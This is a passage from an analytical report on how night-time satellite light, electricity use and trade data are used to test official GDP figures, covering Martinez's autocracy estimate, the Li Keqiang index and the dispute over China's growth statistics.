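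The study also covers episodes in which the direction of change was not in doubt. South Korea's GDP rose by 119 per cent between 1992 and 2008 and its light by 72 per cent, while North Korea's light fell by 7.4 per cent. The contrast is clear, but it is only a rough measurement. In logarithms, South Korean light rose by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output, well below the 1.15 in the model. Different satellites recorded the light in 1992 and 2008, which could explain some of the shortfall.

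Indonesia is a harder test because it concerns a single year. In the Asian financial crisis, its GDP fell by 13 per cent from 1997 to 1998 and its light by 6 per cent. With the annual slope of 0.277, a 6 per cent fall in light implies a fall of less than 2 per cent in output, leaving aside effects common to all countries that year. Light also understated the reported collapse in Rwanda in 1994. Henderson and his co-authors checked whether light generally responds less to bad years than to good ones and found almost identical slopes, 0.279 and 0.274. They suggest that light may be slow to react because lamps are durable goods. If Indonesia's government had reported a fall of only 2 per cent, the light data would have appeared to confirm it.

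### More cautious and more recent estimates

Xi Chen and Yale's William Nordhaus studied the same question at about the same time, using a variant of the same method. *Using luminosity data as a proxy for economic statistics* (Chen and Nordhaus, 2011) compared light with output for whole countries and for grid squares one degree across. Henderson and his co-authors note that their own weight for light is higher than Chen and Nordhaus's.

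The two teams agree on where light helps. Nordhaus told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that in countries with the two worst grades for data quality, D and E, "lights may have value added". In countries with high grades, the errors in ordinary economic surveys are small by comparison. Discover's *City lights reveals economic activity but don't give up ledgers just yet* gives the researchers' examples of places where light is useful as North Korea, Libya, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are in turmoil or lack proper accounts. A state whose large, competent statistical office skews its results for political reasons is a different case, and a grade for technical quality may not reveal the bias.

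Hu and Yao (2019), in *Illuminating Economic Growth*, relaxed some of the original assumptions by letting the error in official GDP depend on a country's statistical capacity. The same two economists then joined Robert Beyer of the World Bank to study quarterly data from VIIRS. Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022), in *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, found another way to supply the missing equation, which does not require a guess about the quality of anyone's GDP. They counted the clear nights behind each reading. If *N* is the number of usable nights in a quarter, then, in the notation used above:

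var(*x*) = *β* × cov(*x*, *z*) + (variance of one night's error) / *N*

Light growth should be noisier in countries with fewer clear nights, so comparing countries by their number of clear nights separates the noise from *β*. For 84 emerging and developing economies from 2013 to 2020, the estimate of *β* was 1.55 (standard error 0.54). In a later version, Beyer and colleagues report values from 1.36 to 1.81 for different groups of countries.

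Beyer and colleagues' best composite gives light-based growth a weight of 67 per cent and official growth 33 per cent, but most of the 67 per cent is really a weight on averages. The light-based prediction combines light growth with each country's own average and an effect for each quarter, and the coefficient on light growth is only 0.0157. After those averages are removed, quarterly light growth typically swings by about 16 percentage points, which moves predicted GDP growth by a quarter of a point. Beyer and colleagues attribute 98 per cent of the variance in light growth to noise. Their variances imply that the light-based prediction is typically wrong by 1.60 points, compared with 1.62 for the averages alone.

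The weight is also uncertain. The same formula would give the light-based prediction a weight of about one-half if *β* were one standard error lower, and about three-quarters if it were one standard error higher.

The light data are noisy partly because a typical pixel in the median developing country has only five usable nights a month. In some countries and quarters, recorded light more than doubled or tripled from one year to the next. Beyer and his co-authors dropped the highest and lowest 5 per cent of light growth rates before making any estimates, and found that the link with GDP was poor if they kept them all. This was reasonable for their purpose, but someone checking a single suspect country may find that its growth rate is among those they would have dropped.

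### Whether the two errors are really independent

The composite is reliable only if the errors in light and in official GDP are unrelated. If they are not, the third equation gains a term:

cov(*x*, *z*) = *β* × var(*y*) + cov(light error, reporting error)

When the extra term is positive, light seems to track true growth better than it really does, and the light-based estimate moves closer to the official one.

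Because satellites and statistical offices work separately, sensor faults should be independent of errors in the official statistics. But the error in the light data also comes from economic activity that gives off little light, and statisticians may overlook some of the same activity, probably including small farms and informal traders. If these prosper, both sources could understate growth.

Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because true growth is unknown. Gibson and colleagues instead tested a closely related assumption, that a single slope links GDP and light in every setting. They used official GDP for counties in China and the United States and for districts in Indonesia, then added the same data up to provinces or states. The slopes changed a great deal. With VIIRS data for 2012 to 2019, the slope in China rose from 0.18 for counties to 0.66 for provinces, while the slope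 in the United States fell from 0.18 for counties to 0.07 for states.

DMSP's compressed scale or other sensor errors could explain part of this. Gibson and his co-authors checked by correcting the other two series with NASA's Black Marble data. After the correction, the slope for Chinese provinces was still more than three times the slope for counties.

The reason seems to be that satellites mainly detect newly lit land. In US counties, a 1 per cent increase in lit area was associated with 0.27 per cent more GDP, while the same increase in the brightness of areas already lit was associated with only 0.03 per cent more. Gibson and his co-authors imagine an Iowa diner that stays open until nine because local farmers have become richer. It closes long before VIIRS passes over, and its outdoor fluorescent tubes would be too weak to detect anyway. If the farmers instead buy winter homes in a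 new Arizona suburb, its street lamps stay on all night and the satellite detects them.

Countries therefore differ in how much light their growth produces. China's light was rising fast enough to double in roughly a decade, whereas American light was declining even as the economy grew by about 2 per cent a year. These differences depend on how urban and how rich a country is, and so does the quality of its statistics. This makes it harder to assume that light errors are independent of reporting errors, though it does not prove that they are correlated.

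Henderson and colleagues tested whether the slope differed between their good-data and bad-data groups. The difference was 0.096, with a standard error of 0.091, so they kept a common slope of 0.327. The test was too imprecise to rule out a difference half as large as the slope.

Using a slope borrowed from elsewhere can easily give the wrong estimate. Gibson and his co-authors reviewed 20 studies that borrowed a slope, most often 0.3. One study estimated that India's sudden withdrawal of banknotes in 2016 had cut light by 12 percentage points, and multiplied this by 0.3 to get a loss of 3.6 points of output. The slopes from VIIRS and Black Marble for Chinese counties would give a loss of between 1.4 and 2.2 points.

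Maps of the world at night can give a misleading impression of how well light measures growth, because they show differences in level between places. Gibson found that VIIRS data predict differences in GDP between European regions 80 per cent better than DMSP data do, but those are also differences in level. Checking a growth rate depends on changes over time, and in the studies of US and Chinese counties and states that Gibson and colleagues reviewed, light explained on average 50 times as much of the variation between places as of those changes.

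### What one country's figure for one year can bear

In the earlier case, a government reports growth of 6 per cent when the economy really grew by 4. With an elasticity of 1.55, light should grow about 3 percentage points less than the official figure implies. In the quarterly data of Beyer and colleagues, the typical error in light growth is 16 points. If the errors in the four quarters were independent, averaging would halve that to 8 points for the year. That corresponds to an error of about 5 points in GDP growth, which is too large for the 2-point exaggeration to be detected.

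A gap of 10 points or more in one year would be unusual enough to justify a closer look. It would not show that the government had lied, since a satellite recalibration, a run of cloudy nights or a new type of street lamp could also cause it. A small gap would not show that the government had been honest either, as the Indonesian case shows.

A longer period helps only somewhat. Over the 13 years that Henderson and his co-authors studied, a typical light error of 2.75 points a year corresponds to about 2.4 points of GDP growth a year. A single country could overstate its growth by 2 points in every one of those years and remain within the normal range. Averaging over 30 such countries reduces the error to about 0.4 points, if their light errors are independent.

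## Testing whether autocracies inflate their growth

Light data are too noisy to test one government's growth figure, but much of the noise averages out across many countries. Martinez pooled data from most of the world in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He found that the same growth in light goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies, and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

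The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, which gives at most about 4,000 yearly observations. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Martinez took average brightness from DMSP, GDP from the World Bank and a measure of political freedom from Freedom House. Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates political rights and civil liberties from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

### The regression

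Martinez set out his main regression in an earlier working paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), which he revised in April 2018:

ln(GDP) = country constant + year constant + *a* × ln(light) + *b* × *R* + *c* × *R* × ln(light) + error

*R* is the regime score, higher for less free countries. The country constant removes permanent differences between countries, such as a habit of leaving streets dark. The year constant removes anything that affects all countries at once, including most of the effect of changing satellites. The term with *b* allows GDP to be higher or lower in less free countries for the same amount of light.

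The last term, the interaction, lets the slope between light and GDP depend on the regime:

slope = *a* + *c* × *R*

The coefficient *c* is the autocracy gradient. Martinez assumes that without manipulation, a country's level of democracy would not systematically affect the relation between its light and its GDP, so *c* would be zero. Most objections to his study concern this assumption.

Earlier work had no such interaction. Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, compared reported growth with growth in light and estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Martinez objected that a fixed gap like this could arise without falsification, for example if autocracies bring electricity to their people at a different pace from democracies with the same income. His own regression allows for a fixed gap in GDP, and he tests for falsification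 only in the slope.

### From the slope to 35 per cent

Science Replication's *Martinez (2022)*, an automated re-run of the published analysis, gives the interaction coefficient as 0.022. The re-run translated the original code into another programming language and got 0.0216. This supports the arithmetic behind one coefficient but does not test whether lying explains the result.

To get from the gradient to an exaggeration, suppose that true growth equals *a* times the growth in light everywhere, and that an autocracy multiplies its true growth by (1 + *s*) before reporting it. Then:

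reported growth = (1 + *s*) × *a* × light growth

The autocracy's slope is (1 + *s*) times the slope in a truthful country, so dividing one slope by the other gives the exaggeration. For a rough illustration, take a slope of 0.22 for the freest countries. Adding 0.022 for each step on the Freedom House scale then gives about 0.28 near the middle, which matches the average slope that Henderson and his co-authors found. A country 3.5 steps less free than the freest has a slope of 0.22 + 3.5 × 0.022 = 0.297, and

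0.297 ÷ 0.22 = 1.35

On these numbers, each step adds 10 per cent, and a country at the bottom of the scale would overstate its growth by 60 per cent. The real pattern is probably less regular, because the least free countries accounted for most of the gradient in the working paper.

The 35 per cent exaggeration is measured relative to the true growth rate, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Dividing the reported rate by 1.35 recovers the true rate, so a reported 6 per cent corresponds to true growth of about 4.4 per cent. Subtracting 35 per cent from the reported rate would give 3.9 per cent, which is too low.

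Martinez's estimate agrees fairly well with Magee and Doces's for a dictatorship whose economy really grows by 3 per cent, since 35 per cent of 3 is about one point. The estimates differ when growth is faster, and at a true rate of 8 per cent Martinez's factor implies an exaggeration of 2.8 points. The same factor would turn a 2 per cent fall in output into a reported fall of 2.7 per cent, which no government has reason to want, so it is best read as an average over many years of mostly positive growth.

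The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. The 2018 version, which used data on 179 countries up to 2008, estimated that the most autocratic regimes inflated their growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. Even a correction of that size would change the growth rankings. Among the 20 countries with the highest reported growth from 1992 to 2008, Freedom House classed four as free and 11 as not free. After Martinez's correction, the top 20 included nine free countries. Estonia, Latvia, South Korea, Cape Verde and the Dominican Republic replaced Bhutan, Laos, the United Arab Emirates, Sudan and Ethiopia.

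### Evidence that governments falsify the figures

A steeper slope could have many causes, but if lying is one of them, the gradient should be larger when a government has more to gain from exaggerating or faces fewer checks. The published study reports both patterns, and the 2018 working paper describes the individual tests.

The gradient was larger in years when growth measured by light was low, and in the year before an election. Martinez also used the income limit of the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries. A government below the limit has a reason not to exaggerate growth, because it could lose aid if the country looks richer. Among countries that started out eligible, the gradient appeared only after they passed the limit. This is good evidence, although the economies of countries that pass the limit are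 also changing, which may affect how they give off light.

The gradient was larger in countries without an elected legislature or executive, without a constitutional court, or with a central bank that did not control monetary policy. It was also larger in civilian dictatorships than in military or royal ones, and in countries with a history of communist rule.

The components of GDP provide a different kind of test. Martinez found the gradient in investment and government spending, where statisticians depend on the government's own information. He found none in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly verify. If the exaggeration is confined to two components, it must be large there. Suppose that they make up 40 per cent of GDP and that every component really grows by 2 per cent. For the total to show 2.7 per cent, the two would have to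 show 3.75 per cent:

0.4 × 3.75 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.7

Honest reporting can explain part of this. Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024), in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*, point out that dictatorships invest relatively more in things whose economic value is hard to assess, notably military goods. If a government accurately records its spending on tanks or an unused airport, GDP rises by that amount, but satellites detect little new activity. Martinez found that changes in the composition of GDP did not explain the gradient, but controlling for composition can't show whether a given project was worth its cost.

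### Other reasons for a steeper slope

Martinez tested whether autocracies simply have different economies by letting the slope vary with a country's mix of industries, urbanisation, spatial concentration and access to electricity. The gradient remained, as it did when he allowed for initial income and for the World Bank's ratings of statistical capacity.

These controls cover only measured factors, and slopes can differ a great deal for other reasons. On Martinez's interpretation, the VIIRS slopes that Gibson, Kim and Li found for counties would suggest that Chinese officials are as honest as American ones, while their slopes for provinces and states would suggest that Chinese officials multiply growth by nine. Neither conclusion is believable. An unexplained difference of 35 per cent is small by comparison, so the case for falsification depends heavily on the tests of incentives and restraints.

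Errors in the light data could also make the slope differ between autocracies and democracies, because noise flattens it. Rich democracies tend to grow slowly and steadily, so noise may account for more of the variation in their light growth than it does in countries with booms and slumps. If true growth explained 40 per cent of the variation in light growth in autocracies and 30 per cent in democracies, the slope would be a third steeper in autocracies (0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33) even if every government reported truthfully.

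Martinez checked for the effects of changing satellites, geographic location and the cap on DMSP's brightness scale, and the gradient remained. Two of his other results count against sensor noise in general. The gradient varies with the electoral calendar, which noise should not cause, and it is steeper for investment than for private consumption and trade, whereas noise should affect all three equally.

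Errors from low-quality statistics are harder to distinguish from deliberate inflation. In *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?*, Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe (2021) list honest difficulties in poorer countries: limited statistical capacity, outdated data and methods, large farm and informal sectors, and few data on prices. These could explain the gradient only if they raised reported growth for a given growth in light, and did so more in less free countries. Nigeria's outdated base year had the opposite effect, causing official figures to miss growth. But sparse price data could bias estimates of real growth in either direction.

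Even when growth figures are exaggerated, the head of government may not have ordered it. Alvarez and his co-authors distinguish deliberate lies from false figures that subordinates produce because they fear punishment for missing a target. Researchers cannot use night-time lights to distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters to an outsider who wants to know true growth, but it matters more to someone judging whether a government could conceal a project on purpose.

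Martinez's method also uses reporting in free countries as its standard. If democracies exaggerate too, he measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate. Suppose democracies overstate growth by 5 per cent. Autocracies would then overstate it by a factor of 1.35 × 1.05, or about 1.42, and report true growth of 2 per cent as 2.8 per cent.

Democracies have also published false statistics. Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) note in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* that Argentina's statistical office reported inflation of about 10 per cent in 2011, when independent sources put it at 25 per cent or more. They also mention Greek public finance figures that the European Union's statistical office found to be wrong.

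### A separate slope for each country

Chan and his colleagues had a further objection to earlier work. Latitude, urbanisation and habits of lighting differ between countries, and a common slope can make such differences look like manipulation. Their study, a working paper for the Munich research network CESifo, therefore estimates a separate slope for each of 132 countries, using data from 1992 to 2008:

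reported growth = year constant + (country's own slope) × light growth + *λ* × *X* + error

*X* is a rating of a feature of the government from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and *λ* is the difference in reported growth associated with it. The ratings come from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service. Chan and his colleagues describe their estimates as markedly more conservative than those of Magee and Doces or of Martinez's 2018 version, but their results hardly differ between a common slope and separate ones. The table gives *λ* in percentage points of growth a year.

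| Rating, from lowest to highest | Common slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic accountability | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Bureaucratic quality | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Freedom from corruption | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Government stability | +6.5 | +6.4 |

With separate slopes, the least accountable governments report growth 1.9 points higher than the most accountable ones with the same growth in light, compared with 2.1 points under a common slope. When Chan and his colleagues include the other ratings, the difference for accountability shrinks to 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.8, and corruption and weak bureaucracies account for most of the original gap. Autocracy may still contribute to inflated figures, because unchecked power may allow corruption, but this result makes it harder to say which feature of a regime is associated with them.

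With separate slopes, however, the method can detect only departures from a country's usual exaggeration. If a government overstated its growth by 35 per cent every year, its slope would be 35 per cent steeper than it should be, and the method would attribute the difference to a peculiarity of the country's lighting. One would therefore expect a smaller estimate even if Martinez were right.

A more serious problem is that light accounts for little of the real growth in these comparisons. In year-to-year changes, 10 per cent more light goes with only about 0.6 per cent more reported GDP in the version with a common slope. This leaves most real growth in the remainder, which Chan and his colleagues interpret as misreporting. The 6.4-point figure for government stability is so large that some of it must be real growth, since fast-growing economies tend to have stable governments. Magee and Doces's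 estimate may have the same weakness, because Chan and his colleagues took the equation from them.

The same caution applies to the main finding of Chan and his colleagues, which is about democracies. When reported growth exceeds what light predicts by one percentage point, the share of people who intend to vote for the governing party later rises by about half a point. Chan and his colleagues see this as a reward for manipulation, but voters may instead be responding to real growth that the satellites missed.

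In a secondary result that bears on Martinez's election test, they found that autocracies' reported growth was about 1.0 point higher in election years than light and the ratings would predict (standard error 0.4), with no rise in the year before. Martinez found the larger gradient in the year before elections. Both studies link exaggeration to elections but differ on the timing. Real spending to win votes could explain some of the rise.

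### Newer data and later studies

Martinez's data end in 2013, as do DMSP's original annual images. Chiovelli and colleagues built a corrected series that runs to 2023. They designed it to track local development in poor regions and did not compare regimes, but economists could use it to repeat Martinez's test with ten more years of data and less distortion in bright places. They would have to account for countries switching to LED lamps at different times.

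VIIRS alone gives a shorter record. Beyer, Hu and Yao found a slope of 0.0157 in their quarterly data. A slope 35 per cent steeper would be 0.021, and researchers would need a great many observations to tell the two apart. Finding no gradient in such data would be weak evidence that governments had become more honest.

Some later studies use Martinez's corrections without testing them. Alvarez and his co-authors replaced official GDP with Martinez's corrected figures and found that the association between economic freedom and income was 1.1 to 1.62 times as strong. A stronger association was almost inevitable, because the corrections lower GDP most in countries with little political freedom, which usually have little economic freedom too. The result shows why it matters whether Martinez is right, but it doesn't make his estimate more certain.

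Recent work on growth suggests that autocracies are too varied for one exaggeration factor to fit them all. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist regimes, which depend on one leader, from those with established institutions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Personalism and the returns to democracy* (2025), the study compared eight GDP series and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist regimes. Growth in institutionalised dictatorships was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. The study is not about misreporting, but if institutionalised dictatorships exaggerate by anything like 35 per cent, and the GDP series carry that exaggeration, their apparent equality with democracies is partly false.

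### Why the average cannot convict one country

Individual states may overstate their growth by much more or less than the average of 35 per cent. Suppose half of a group of autocracies report truthfully and the other half overstate growth by 70 per cent. If one state from each half reports growth of 6 per cent, the truthful one grew by 6 per cent and the other by about 3.5. Dividing both reported figures by 1.35 gives about 4.4, which is too low for the truthful state and still too high for the other.

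A correction of this kind adjusts a country's reported growth according to its regime score. The country's own light affects the result only as one of thousands of observations used to estimate the gradient. Two states with the same score and reported growth would get the same corrected figure even if light had doubled in one and stayed flat in the other. The removal of Ethiopia or Bhutan from the list of fastest growers therefore does not show that either country inflated its own figures.

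Night-time light data are too imprecise to reliably detect a typical exaggeration in a single country's reported growth. For a state that reports 6 per cent growth, the average exaggeration is about 1.6 percentage points, which is less than the typical error of a light-based estimate for one country, even over 13 years.

When there is no other information about an unfree state, the group result is still a reason to expect its true growth to be somewhat lower than it reports, and to check its figures for investment and government spending more closely than those for trade. Evidence about that particular state, such as customs records or an official's confession, should count for more than the group average.

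### Why false GDP figures do not imply false electricity figures

A government can overstate real GDP without changing its electricity statistics, for example by understating inflation. Electricity figures have to fit an energy balance, whereas a false GDP deflator need not match any physical quantity.

One comparison suggests that electricity figures may be less distorted than GDP figures. In *Juking the Stats*, Wallace asked when governments manipulate economic statistics. According to Martinez, he found that autocracies report higher GDP growth than democracies with the same growth in electricity consumption. If autocracies use electricity in much the same way as democracies, their GDP growth must be more inflated than their electricity growth. But the comparison doesn't show how much either figure is inflated, because overstating GDP growth by 3 points and electricity growth by 1 leaves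 the same gap as overstating GDP growth by 2 and electricity growth not at all.

The motives also differ. Martinez's tests concern governments that want to look more successful than they are, while a government with an undeclared AI project would want to underreport its electricity use or attribute it to something else. A state might exaggerate its growth without hiding electricity use, or the reverse, so the autocracy gradient can't be used to estimate how often states hide consumption.

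If a government inflated its electricity growth as Martinez believes autocracies inflate GDP growth, the error could exceed the consumption of a large computing project. In a country that uses 1,000 TWh a year and whose consumption really grows by 4 per cent, or 40 TWh, overstating that growth by 35 per cent would add 14 TWh that nobody used. A computing project drawing a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, so an outsider who subtracted all known uses from the reported total could mistake the remainder for a project that did not exist.

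## The Li Keqiang index and the dispute over China's growth

Economists have compared GDP with electricity use most persistently in China. The best-known version is the Li Keqiang index, which Li himself did not compile. On 12 March 2007 Li, then party secretary of Liaoning province, had dinner with the American ambassador. According to US Embassy Beijing's *Fifth Generation Star Li Keqiang Discusses Domestic Challenges, Trade Relations with Ambassador* (2007), a confidential cable to Washington, Li called GDP figures "man-made" and said that he watched electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans instead. He trusted the cargo figures because the railway charges by weight, and the loan figures because banks charge interest. Liaoning had reported growth of 12.8 per cent for 2006, while its electricity use rose by 10 per cent.

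WikiLeaks released the cable in 2010, when Li was vice premier, and AFP's *Top Chinese official says some economic data man-made* (2010) was among the early reports. Li had been talking about a single province in the rust belt, but The Economist combined the three figures into an index for the whole country that same year, as it recalls in *How to measure China's true economic growth* (2023).

### The formula and its weights

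The Li Keqiang index is a weighted average of three growth rates:

index = *w*₁ × electricity growth + *w*₂ × rail freight growth + *w*₃ × loan growth

Li never specified the weights, and compilers use different ones. The simplest version gives each component a third. *Measurement Muddle*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights of 40 per cent for electricity, 25 for freight and 35 for loans as standard. *China's Li Keqiang Index*, by the futures exchange operator CME Group, uses 40, 20 and 40, as does a Bloomberg version. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, estimated the weights from night lights and gave most of the weight to loans.

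Suppose electricity use grows by 1 per cent and lending by 14 per cent, while rail freight falls by 10 per cent. These invented figures resemble China's in 2015, when freight fell sharply and lending kept growing.

| Version | Electricity | Freight | Loans | Index in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.7% |
| CSIS's standard weights | 40% | 25% | 35% | 2.8% |
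| CME Group and Bloomberg | 40% | 20% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | 33% | 8% | 59% | 7.8% |

If the government had reported growth of 6 per cent, that figure would look grossly exaggerated compared with the simple average and too low compared with the last version.

The index is not in the same units as GDP, so analysts need to convert it before comparing the two. Even after conversion, the result depends on the choice of weights. For the last quarter of 2015, Clark and colleagues estimated growth of 6.3 per cent with equal weights and 8.2 per cent with their own, against an official 6.6 per cent (all three are changes in logarithms).

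Compilers also differ over how to measure lending. Li spoke of loans disbursed, which suggests new lending, whereas CME Group uses total outstanding loans. If outstanding loans start at 100 billion yuan and rise by 10 billion in one year and 12 billion in the next, new lending grows by 20 per cent in the second year, while the total grows by about 11 per cent. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, although the index is usually compared with real GDP growth.

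### Growth without energy after 1997

The dispute is older than the index. Thomas Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that China's official figures had been greatly exaggerated since 1998. As Rawski (2001), in *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, pointed out, official real GDP rose by 24.7 per cent between 1997 and 2000 while energy consumption fell by 12.8 per cent. For both to be true, energy use per unit of output had to fall by 30 per cent in three years:

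0.872 ÷ 1.247 = 0.70

He looked for precedents in four periods of rapid growth in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself between 1957 and 1991. Energy use rose in all four, by 20 to 85 per cent. China's industrial figures for 1998 looked just as odd, since production supposedly rose by 10.75 per cent although physical output fell for 53 of the 94 major products.

Rawski's estimate of growth rested on weaker evidence. In 1998 airlines were discounting domestic tickets by 30 to 40 per cent, and their mostly well-off customers were probably getting richer, yet domestic passenger traffic grew by only 2.2 per cent. He took that as an upper limit for economic growth, which was officially 7.8 per cent. For 1998 to 2001 he proposed total growth of between 0.4 and 11.4 per cent, compared with the official 34.5 per cent, and admitted that his figures were little more than guesses. After an earlier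 paper of his made similar criticisms, an official at the National Bureau of Statistics asked why he thought he could do better than the bureau.

The China specialist Nicholas Lardy replied that stagnation was unlikely, because imports had risen by 70 per cent between 1997 and 2001 and government revenue by 90 per cent. Movshuk (2002), in *The Reliability of China's Growth Figures*, answered that a campaign against smuggling had brought existing trade into the customs records. Using the exports that China's trading partners recorded, he estimated that imports had risen by 36 per cent. That is still about 8 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with Rawski's lowest estimates. Rawski's argument also depended on the energy total being right. If statisticians had missed some of the coal that China burned, the contradiction would be smaller.

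Most other economists made a milder claim. All but one of their estimates collected by Movshuk for the period after the 1978 reforms put growth about 2 percentage points a year below the official rate. He traced much of the gap to the deflator. Chinese enterprises had to report their output at both current and base-year prices, and many entered the same number for both, which implied no inflation. In the 1990s the median yearly price rise was 0.4 per cent in the reports of collectively owned industrial firms, but 6.5 per cent in the bureau's own survey of producer prices. For industry as a whole the deflator rose by 4.8 per cent, which overstated real growth by about 1.7 points a year. This kind of error does not affect the electricity and freight figures, so a comparison with them could detect it.

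### Local officials and the national total

The way China collects its data may also exaggerate growth. Local governments supply most of the figures behind the national accounts, and Beijing rewards local officials for meeting growth targets. The National Bureau of Statistics knows this and adjusts the local figures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, put the average adjustment since the mid-2000s at about 5 per cent of GDP.

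To judge whether the adjustment was large enough, Chen and colleagues estimated GDP from local indicators that officials were less likely to manipulate. *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, a summary from the NBER, an American research organisation, explains that the bureau's corrections were roughly right until 2008 but increasingly too small after that. Chen and colleagues concluded that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 points a year lower than reported. Because the error compounds, a GDP figure that was correct in 2008 would be 13 or 14 per cent too high by 2016 if growth was 6.3 per cent a year rather than 8. They also found that industrial output accounted for the whole gap between local and national figures on the production side.

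The pattern of provincial growth rates fits this account. *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, describes a working paper by Zhang and colleagues on provincial growth targets. Many provinces reported growth just above their target, and very few reported growth below it. Real effort could produce some of this bunching, because a governor about to miss a target might bring forward a construction project.

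Wallace tested for manipulation by comparing each province's reported GDP growth with its electricity growth. GDP makes headlines and affects officials' careers, while few people pay attention to a province's electricity figures. He therefore expected officials to inflate GDP and leave the electricity figures alone, especially when a province's leadership was changing. He found a wider gap between the two growth rates in years of leadership turnover.

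Suppose a province's GDP normally grows 2 points faster than its electricity use, because it has many offices and few smelters, and the gap widens to 3 points whenever its leaders change. The mix of industries can explain the usual 2 points but not the extra point, unless the mix also changes with the leadership. For example, a new party secretary might close old steelworks, which would cut electricity use by a larger percentage than GDP. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* notes that Wallace's result doesn't show that the figures are biased in the long run. His test would also miss a province that exaggerated by the same amount every year.

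The gap between provincial and national growth rates has since closed. CSIS suggests that local officials may have less reason to lie, that Beijing may have imposed stricter rules and inspections, or that it may only have made sure everyone's distorted figures agree. The change is consistent with all three explanations, and outsiders have lost one of their few ways to detect inconsistencies.

### Exports to China as an independent check

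Rawski, Wallace and Movshuk mostly compared Chinese figures with each other. In *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco used a benchmark that the Chinese government doesn't compile. They took the exports to China and Hong Kong that the United States, the euro area and Japan recorded between 2000 and 2014, which make up 35 to 40 per cent of the world's exports to China. A country usually imports more when its economy is doing well, so they checked which Chinese statistics moved most closely with these imports.

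They started with ten indicators, including electricity, rail freight, bank lending, retail sales and the use of raw materials. Ten indicators can form 1,023 different groups (2¹⁰ − 1). For each group they calculated the first principal component, a weighted average that captures as much as possible of the movement the series share, and put it into a regression:

import growth = constant + *β* × principal component + *γ* × change in exchange rate + error

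Reported GDP had almost no connection with imports until around the start of 2008, during the global financial crisis. Afterwards it tracked imports about as well as electricity did, and among single indicators only rail freight did better. The best combination of indicators was electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales, which explained 88 per cent of the variation in import growth from 2008 to 2014. Li's three indicators did only slightly better than GDP, because lending contributed almost nothing.

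An index picked from 1,023 candidates using 28 quarters of data may fit well partly by chance. In the years before 2008, the winning group ranked 612th and explained 13 per cent of the variation. To reduce the risk of a chance result, Fernald and colleagues chose groups using data up to 2012 and then predicted imports for 2013 and 2014. The groups still predicted imports fairly well, and adding GDP made the predictions worse, but the test covered only eight quarters.

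Imports are also a biased benchmark. They include parts and materials for factories, which use a lot of electricity and send goods by rail, but few services such as haircuts or hospital care. Comparing indicators with imports therefore favors electricity and freight.

### Night lights as referee

Clark and colleagues, two of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, chose night lights as their benchmark. They did not try to read growth from the lights directly. In fact, Chinese light growth and official GDP growth showed no correlation from year to year between 2005 and 2013, largely because of the erratic DMSP satellites. Instead they compared 27 provinces or groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013 and asked which indicators grew fastest where light grew fastest:

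ln(light) = province constant + year constant + 0.153 × ln(electricity) + 0.035 × ln(freight) + 0.275 × ln(loans) + error

If errors in the light data are unrelated to errors in the three indicators, the coefficients are proportional to the best possible weights. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 0.463, gives the weights of 33, 8 and 59 per cent in the table above. With these weights, estimated growth in late 2015 was 8.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7.1 to 9.2). They saw no sign of the collapse that the financial press was reporting, and thought official figures might even understate growth, perhaps by missing some services.

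The estimate depends heavily on bank lending, which kept growing in 2015 while freight fell. Without lending, the same method gave much lower figures of 4.3 per cent using the available indicators from Barclays' growth index and 5.3 per cent using those from Bloomberg's. Adding price indices raised both to about 8.8 per cent. The paper takes the higher figures as support for its conclusion, since the data determined the choice of model. A sceptic might reasonably conclude that the method can't estimate the growth rate to within several percentage points.

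Using lights as a benchmark may also overstate how well loans track output, because satellites mainly detect newly lit land and banks lend heavily for construction. A province that borrowed to build half-empty suburbs would shine more brightly without producing much more. Clark and his co-authors controlled for the output of agriculture, industry and services, and the coefficient on loans hardly changed, but these sectors are too broad to isolate construction. According to The Economist, two of them and a colleague suggested in a later paper replacing loans with a measure of the money supply, because bank credit figures had missed a crackdown on shadow lending.

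### Why the tests disagree

Fernald and his co-authors found that GDP became more informative after 2008, while Chen and his co-authors found that it became more exaggerated. Both can be right. Suppose the statistics bureau adds 1.7 points to true growth every year:

reported growth = true growth + 1.7

Reported growth then rises and falls exactly with true growth, so it would pass a test based on correlation. Chen and his co-authors were estimating the level of GDP, and Fernald and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether that level is accurate.

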